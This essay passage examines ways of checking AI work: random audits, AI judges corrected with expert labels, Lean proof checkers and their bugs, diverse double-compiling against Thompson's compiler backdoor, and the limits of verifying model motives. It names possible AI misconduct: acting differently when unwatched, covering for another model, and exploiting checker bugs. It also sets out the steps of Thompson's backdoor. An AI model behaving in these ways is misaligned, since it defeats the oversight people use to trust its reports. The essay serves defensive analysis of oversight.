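The required sample size depends on the limit the auditor wants and hardly at all on the number of claims. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 checks that find no false claims, whether the models have approved 100,000 claims or 100 million. If the auditor finds one false claim among 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and if she finds three, to about 2.6%.

If an audit of 300 claims finds none false, nearly 1,000 of the 100,000 could still be false, and the audit doesn't identify them. If the auditor would miss half of the false claims she checks, the upper limit on the share of false claims doubles to 2%. The sample must be random so that the models can't choose which claims she sees. The result doesn't cover next month's claims if the developer has changed the models or the kind of work. The same audit can also serve as the spot checks that give models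 a reason to be honest under peer prediction.

A developer might try to reduce the number of expert labels it needs by having a model judge grade most of the answers and using a few expert labels to correct the judge's bias. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) calculates how far this can reduce that number. Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge correctly grades 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The judge passes 810 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so it reports a score of 82% instead of 90%. Experts can grade a random sample of the answers, find that the judge's marks are about eight points too low on average, and add those points back.

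The corrected score is right on average, but it still needs many expert labels to be precise. Of the 180 answers that the judge marks wrong, 90 are actually right, so its objections are no better than coin flips. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the truth, the judge multiplies the value of each expert label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In this example ρ² is 0.39, so the factor is 1.6, and the developer needs about 610 labels instead of 1,000. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's marks are right no more often than the model's answers, so such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, however many answers it grades.

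The theorem assumes right-or-wrong scores, a judge that is right at least half the time, a random sample of labelled answers, and a correction that is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes. The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it could at best cut the number of labels to a quarter. In experiments on two benchmarks, right-or-wrong scores saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem also applies to human judges, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they grade would save no more labels than an AI judge.

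Human labels may be more useful if the developer makes stronger assumptions. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that human and AI raters respond to the same small set of underlying features but weigh them differently. Its method learns these features from the AI ratings alone, then uses human labels to learn how people weigh them.

They tested this on simulated panels of 20 judges with a shared bias, using 100 or 400 human labels. If the judges differed enough in other ways, the method estimated human ratings as accurately as it did with a panel of unrelated judges. This was true even when the shared bias made the judges prefer the opposite of what people preferred, because a judge that is reliably wrong is informative once a few labels have made the pattern clear. The method did worse when the judges were near-copies of one another whose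 preferences only partly matched people's preferences or were unrelated to them. With 400 labels, its error reached about twice the usual level. Near-copies measure nearly the same thing, so using the human labels to reweight them makes little difference.

This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, whose limit applies to methods that assume nothing about why the judge errs. The result depends on the assumed features, and the simulation can't show how varied real panels are. Kohli and Li and colleagues measured low numbers of effective votes, which is a reason for caution. Because the human labels record people's preferences, the method also can't correct a mistake that people share with the judges. On real data, though, Maia Polo and colleagues used only 10% of the available human ratings to tell how well different models handled particular kinds of task.

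### Proof checkers

A proof checker gives much stronger assurance than an audit because it examines every step instead of a sample. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from fixed logical rules. The kernel doesn't rely on the author's judgment, so its check works just as well when the author is dishonest or careless, or shares blind spots with other models.

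On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day, but the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had carefully reviewed the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the proof without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement and not a similar one. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step.

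*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran this check using Claude Code, so a Claude model helped check a proof that Claude had helped find. But the proof-checking kernels determined the results, and Rubinstein published the scripts so anyone can rerun them.

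People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. That mistake would prevent any valid proof, but a different mistake might make a hard theorem easy to prove.

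Of 290 OpenAI mathematics papers that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. A theorem's formal statement can also be long. In a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, the essential definitions span about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most complicated definitions.

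A valid formal proof doesn't guarantee that the argument in the accompanying paper is sound. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about the equations of fluid flow doesn't match its written proof. An AI that translates a paper into Lean can replace a faulty step with one that works. The theorem is then true, but a reader who relies on the paper's reasoning may be misled.

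Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's official kernel and an independent checker called nanoda both accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

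De Moura, who created Lean, argues that independent checkers still work, since the false proof needed two different bugs and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs in a newer version. Paulson (2026) sees less value in them, and writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. His objection is fair, but the evidence is limited because there have been few such errors to catch. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that the arrangement worked well for many years, until AI models became very good at finding bugs.

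Breitner responded by having Claude write a new checker, con-leche, and prove that it can't accept a false proof. The official kernel checked Claude's argument, and con-leche was later among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. Claude therefore helped produce both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers, but people trust con-leche because another program checked the argument for its correctness, not because Claude vouched for it. A bug in the official kernel could still have let through a mistake in that argument, which is one reason to run checkers written by other people.

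Con-leche could also fail if there is a bug in its compiler, the program that turns its code into machine instructions. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes how Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, Rust, and then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code, to prove that the new version follows the same algorithm. Lean and Rust use different compilers, which are very unlikely to have the same bug.

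### Checking one compiler with another

Ken Thompson explained in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how such a tool could be deliberately corrupted without leaving a trace in its code. A *compiler* translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer runs. Programmers often use one version of a compiler to compile the next. Thompson's attack has four steps:

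1. Add a rule to the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it inserts a secret password.
2. Add another rule so that, whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both rules.
3. Compile the altered source code once and install the result.
4. Delete both rules from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but the installed compiler still contains both rules. If an engineer reads the source, finds nothing wrong and recompiles it, the installed compiler inserts both rules into the new version. The corruption passes from one version to the next, much as a fault can pass down a chain of AI models that each approve their successor.

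David A. Wheeler developed a defence called *diverse double-compiling*, which he published in 2005. Suppose an engineer suspects compiler A. Compiling its source code with A gives an exact copy of A, but that would happen whether A was honest or corrupted. The engineer therefore brings in an unrelated compiler, T:

1. Compile A's source code with T to produce a new compiler, B. Its machine code differs from A's because T translates differently, but B should behave as the source code describes.
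2. Compile A's source code again, this time with B, to produce compiler C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A doesn't contain Thompson's hidden rules, A and B do the same job, so they should produce identical machine code from the same source, and C will match A exactly. If A does contain the rules, C will differ from A, because B doesn't have them and can't add them to C.

T only has to be free of the corruption that would make it add A's hidden rules. It can be slow, have bugs in features that A's source code never uses, or even hide a back door for some other program. If T adds something different, the final comparison will probably fail, and the engineer will investigate. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers so that they led to the same machine code to go undetected.

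The method requires compilation to be exactly repeatable, because otherwise a harmless timestamp could cause a mismatch. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source and decide whether it is safe.

Developers can't do the same for the behaviour of a language model. Training turns data and code into a model's weights, much as a compiler turns source code into machine code. If a developer could repeat a training run exactly on independent equipment, matching weights would show that nobody had tampered with them afterwards. But people can't work out what a model will do by reading its training data. Cloud and colleagues showed this by training a model on sequences of numbers generated by another model that had a preference for owls, which the first model then picked up.

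### What the checks cost and what they can reach

Formal proof used to be extremely laborious. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking very large proofs still requires powerful computers. Xena reports that an attempt to compile the Fermat proof ran out of memory, and that compiling it required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

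| Check | Main cost | What it can establish | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of 300 random items | About 100 hours of expert time, at 20 minutes per item | A limit on the share of approved items that are false | Whether each audited item is true |
| Human labels with an AI judge | At least half the usual labels, if the judge is no better than the model | A model's average score | The right mark for each labelled answer |
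| Proof checker | Computing time and an exact statement of the claim | That a theorem is true, or that a program meets its specification | Whether the statement means what they intended |
| Diverse double-compiling | A second compiler and exactly repeatable compilation | That a compiler matches its source code | Whether the source code is safe |

Audits can cover the widest range of claims, because experts can investigate almost any question that has a discoverable answer. Proof checkers give the most certainty, but only about claims that someone can state exactly. For example, a proof could establish that the shop's refund program gives a full refund to every customer who cancels within 14 days of delivery, but not that the shop meant to count the 14 days from delivery rather than from the order.

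### Motives and future conduct

Outside checks today cannot establish that a model reports faults out of honesty rather than because it expects someone to check. They also cannot establish that the model would behave the same way if it were certain nobody was watching, that no rare situation would lead it to pursue a harmful goal, or that it would refuse to cover for another model when both had much more to gain.

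Audits provide evidence about conduct, but only in situations like those the auditors sample. If a model misbehaves once in a million sessions, an audit of 300,000 random sessions has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. A larger audit would be more likely to include rare misbehavior that already occurs, but it wouldn't reveal misbehavior that depends on an opportunity the model hasn't had yet.

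Proof checkers can't verify that a language model is honest, because nobody has an exact definition of honesty that covers everything a model might say or do. Even with such a definition, a proof would have to cover the model's billions of parameters and every situation it could face.

Reading a model's internal activity might eventually provide better evidence about its motives. But researchers can label a motive with confidence only in models they have deliberately trained to have it. They can't tell whether a probe trained on those labels will recognise a motive that arose some other way in a new model. Even when looking for simple factual mistakes, Gorbett and colleagues' detector became much less accurate on unfamiliar data.

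Developers can sometimes check the system around the model instead of the model itself. A proof that a program cannot reach the customer database, for example, holds regardless of the goals of the model that wrote the program, if the proof's assumptions about the computer and network are correct.
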